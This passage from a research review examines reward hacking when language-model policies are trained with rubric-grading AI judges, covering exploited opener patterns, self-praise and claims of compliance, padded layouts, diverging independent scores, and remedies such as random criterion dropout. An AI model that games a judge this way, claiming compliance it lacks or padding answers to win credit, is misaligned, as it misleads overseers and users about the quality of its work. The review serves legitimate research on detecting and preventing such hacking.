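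Even without dividing by the standard deviation, a step some versions of GRPO omit, an accepted response would have been worth about twice as much on the hard problems as on the easier ones. The two sets differed in source as well as difficulty, and no training run used problems from a single source. However, the pattern agrees with Zhou's self-play experiments, in which approval rose furthest above accuracy for policies that were usually wrong.

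### How far the result carries

The evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Larger policies may find patterns that aren't among the 14. In the main runs, the planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than anyone would leave in by accident. In the six later runs, they made up 3% to 3.8%, which is closer to practice. A policy can also pick up such patterns from a teacher's answers without anyone planting them, as may have happened in *OPD Before RL*.

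The figure of 1.92 is not a safety limit. Lyu and colleagues fitted the step t at which exploitation began to the exposure x:

ln t = 5.64 − 1.03 ln x.

Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. For the pattern in the worked example, at 1.84, the formula gives about 150 steps, well within the length of a run. The formula is based only on runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure how likely exploitation was, but it gives no reason to think that a pattern just under 1.92 is harmless.

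Long training runs could also make up for a low propensity. In the main runs, policies collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before exploiting it. At the natural rate of 19 in 174,760, the formula gives a wait of about 11,000 steps, or nearly three million responses, if the judge accepts every response containing the pattern. Reflection AI's training run was far longer. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the exposures the formula was fitted to, and a rare pattern might die out first, since the planted patterns became rarer unless the judge accepted them. Even so, the absence of exploitation in 300 steps is weak evidence about what would happen in a run as long as Reflection AI's.

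Newer judges accept openers much less often. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems, and Qwen3.8-27B on 1.5%. But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7%, so the improvement doesn't extend to every empty response.

### Cues that come with fluent answers

A policy can discover worked steps and claims of compliance much more easily than a bare opener. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) found that, on 541 instruction-following prompts, an untrained policy ended 10 responses with a summary or self-assessment and explicitly claimed compliance in one. That rate of about 0.2% is some 17 times the combined rate of all 14 of Lyu and colleagues' patterns, though the models and prompts differ and a rate based on one response is unreliable. After GRPO training with a reward called Rubric-ARM, the policy ended 133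 responses this way and claimed compliance in 56 of them. With another reward, Rubric-RM, it ended only 17 this way and made one claim. The outcome evidently depends on the reward as well as on what the policy already tends to produce.

Exposure needs some adapting for these cues. A bare opener replaces the answer, so the judge either accepts the whole response or doesn't. A claim of self-verification at the end of a real answer may win credit on one or two criteria, so it should be assessed by the reward it adds. A policy may write a displayed derivation in every response, and in that case the derivation's presence gives no response an advantage under GRPO, because the whole group shares it. Training can still favour derivations that convince the judge more, such as tidier ones, and this can begin without any discovery because the policy already writes derivations.

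Some rubrics explicitly reward displays of rigour. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) reproduces a 16-item rubric from its training data for a simple question about rolling a die. One criterion requires at least four numbered sections with headings, another requires a logical, step-by-step order, and a third requires the calculation to be typeset in LaTeX. These criteria are reasonable, but a policy can meet them by using the same layout for every question.

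In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured how long a policy takes to find different cues when each earns the same reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with one judge that scored responses against the rubric and another that only checked for a chosen feature. The reward was the rubric score plus 0.5 if the feature was present. They recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers.

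They also computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. This is the odds of finding the feature in a response that did the task well, divided by the odds of finding it in one that did not. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in poor responses.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Training data | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
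| Polite or reassuring closing | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words or phrases | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words or phrases | Instruction following | 1.09 | 116 |
| Three-part layout | Instruction following | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instruction following | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise, which included statements that the response met the user's requirements, took the longest to appear on both datasets. Wang, Hao and colleagues explain this by the odds ratio, arguing that a feature spreads more easily when it accompanies good answers than when it accompanies poor ones, whose lower scores hold it back. That is plausible, but the comparison covers six runs and doesn't show how often each feature occurred at the start. Self-praise may have been rarer then, which could explain the delay.

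The policy started exploiting self-praise late, but self-praise then spread rapidly within 100 steps, as the feature did in every run except the one with the three-part layout. Qwen3-4B could already produce self-praise 95% of the time when asked, compared with 66% for the layout, so the model had little left to learn about self-praise. Of the features tested, self-praise also harmed task performance the most. On an instruction-following benchmark, the policy scored 23.7% after training with the self-praise bonus, 33.3% after training without any bonus, and 31.7% before training. On the health benchmark, the corresponding scores were 36.1%, 47.4% and 42.8%.

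### When the judge's score and independent scores part

Nobody can subtract the bonus from an ordinary judge's score, so researchers have a second judge, or a panel, grade the same policy as training proceeds. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on similar data with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its responses to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. The table gives the independent scores in percent. Steps are not the same size in the two studies.

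| Training judge and subject | Independent grader | Best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4.1 | 29.3 at step 200 | 27.7 at step 450 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-4.1 | 31.9 at step 350 | 31.6 at step 450 |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.2 near step 240 | 28.2 on average, steps 400–600 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.5 near step 200 | about 46 at step 600 |

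In the three runs against GPT-4o-mini, the training judge's score kept rising after the independent score had peaked. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run, the gap between GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grew from 29 to 44 points. A grader that was merely stricter would produce a constant gap, so the widening means either that the responses were getting worse or that the policy had moved towards answers on which the two judges disagree more. The text of the late responses supports the first explanation. They consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and with no penalty for length, every late response to the science questions ran to the length limit.

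The *Reward Hacking* study also measured how much of what the policy newly learned was spurious. Every 25 steps, it took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and computed what share of them, by weight, all three members of the reference panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In medicine, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points, so the larger policy was no less prone to exploit the judge.

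In 32.9% of the false credits, the judge accepted a response that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In another 16.6%, the response stated the main point but lacked the reason or qualification that the criterion required. Asserting a point without explaining it is close to making an unsupported claim, though the policy need not say that it has complied. These proportions stayed about the same throughout training. The policy seems to have increasingly exploited errors that the judge was already making on ordinary answers, as one would expect of cues that the policy was already likely to produce when training began.

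Another measure in the study uses no judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the measure compares the probabilities the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should converge as training succeeds. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. Claims of compliance can't raise it by persuading a judge, but it relies on the policy writing good answers when the rubric is in view.

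### What a stronger judge changes

With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the newly credited criteria in medicine and 19% to 28% in science, and these shares did not rise during training. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, made about a seventh as many false credits as GPT-4o-mini, with nearly the same proportion of each kind. It lowered the false-positive rate without changing the policy's propensities.

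Training with the rubric improved the medical answers by the rubric's criteria but not overall. When the three panel models used the rubric to compare answers from before and after training, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4%, and rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but less accurate, by 0.85 points, and much less concise. The answers had nearly tripled in length. The policy didn't need to fool the judge, because the rubric rewarded the appearance of thoroughness and the judge applied it correctly.

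### What a penalty changes

In that study's rubrics, criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%, and less than half of that was for factual correctness. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the second group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, a response can gain more from an extra assertion under the inclusion criteria than it can lose under the second group.

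A penalty aimed at one cue may move the policy to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of these runs, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. In the other two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. They had planted many other patterns it could exploit, so the delay might be much longer for a policy whose next-best cue is rare. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern exploited first in three of the four runs, which suggests blocking cues in order of exposure rather than how easily they fool the judge.

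A program that checks whether a response followed instructions can penalize claims of compliance even if nobody designed it to. The policy trained with Rubric-ARM failed 63% of the capitalization requirements in the instruction-following test. A looser version of the test, which also tries each response without its first line, its last line and its bold or italic formatting, raised accuracy by 12 points. Many of the failures were therefore caused by text the policy had added around its answer, which included headings as well as claims of compliance. Because a claim of compliance can itself break an instruction, adding one would have lowered the policy's reward instead of raising it if a program had supplied the reward for such requirements.

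### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't require foreseeing the cue. At each training step, they removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always leaving at least three. They scored all 16 responses to a question with the same reduced rubric, so the scores remained comparable. A layout that satisfies one criterion then earns reward only at steps where that criterion remains.

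For Qwen3-8B, dropping about half the rubric's criteria raised the average independent score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5% in science and from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine. The training reward hardly changed. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

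Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward numbered steps and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing each group as a unit raises this to 50%. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that grouping improved the independent score by 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three policy sizes.

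Most of these figures come from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, which was trained twice with each kind of dropout. Dropping criteria individually gave 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, while dropping them in groups gave 25.1% and 25.9%. The single run without dropout gave 23.2%. The reported gain of 2.8 points from grouping compares the second runs. In the first runs, grouping scored about one point lower. Variation of this size could account for most of the gains in medicine, but probably not for the seven-point gain in science.

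Randomly dropping criteria should also work better against some cues than others. A fixed layout is rewarded through particular criteria, so it loses that reward when they are dropped. A sentence claiming that the response meets every requirement could sway the judge on whichever criteria remain, so it might be rewarded at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues did not count such claims, but searching their saved responses would be enough to test this.
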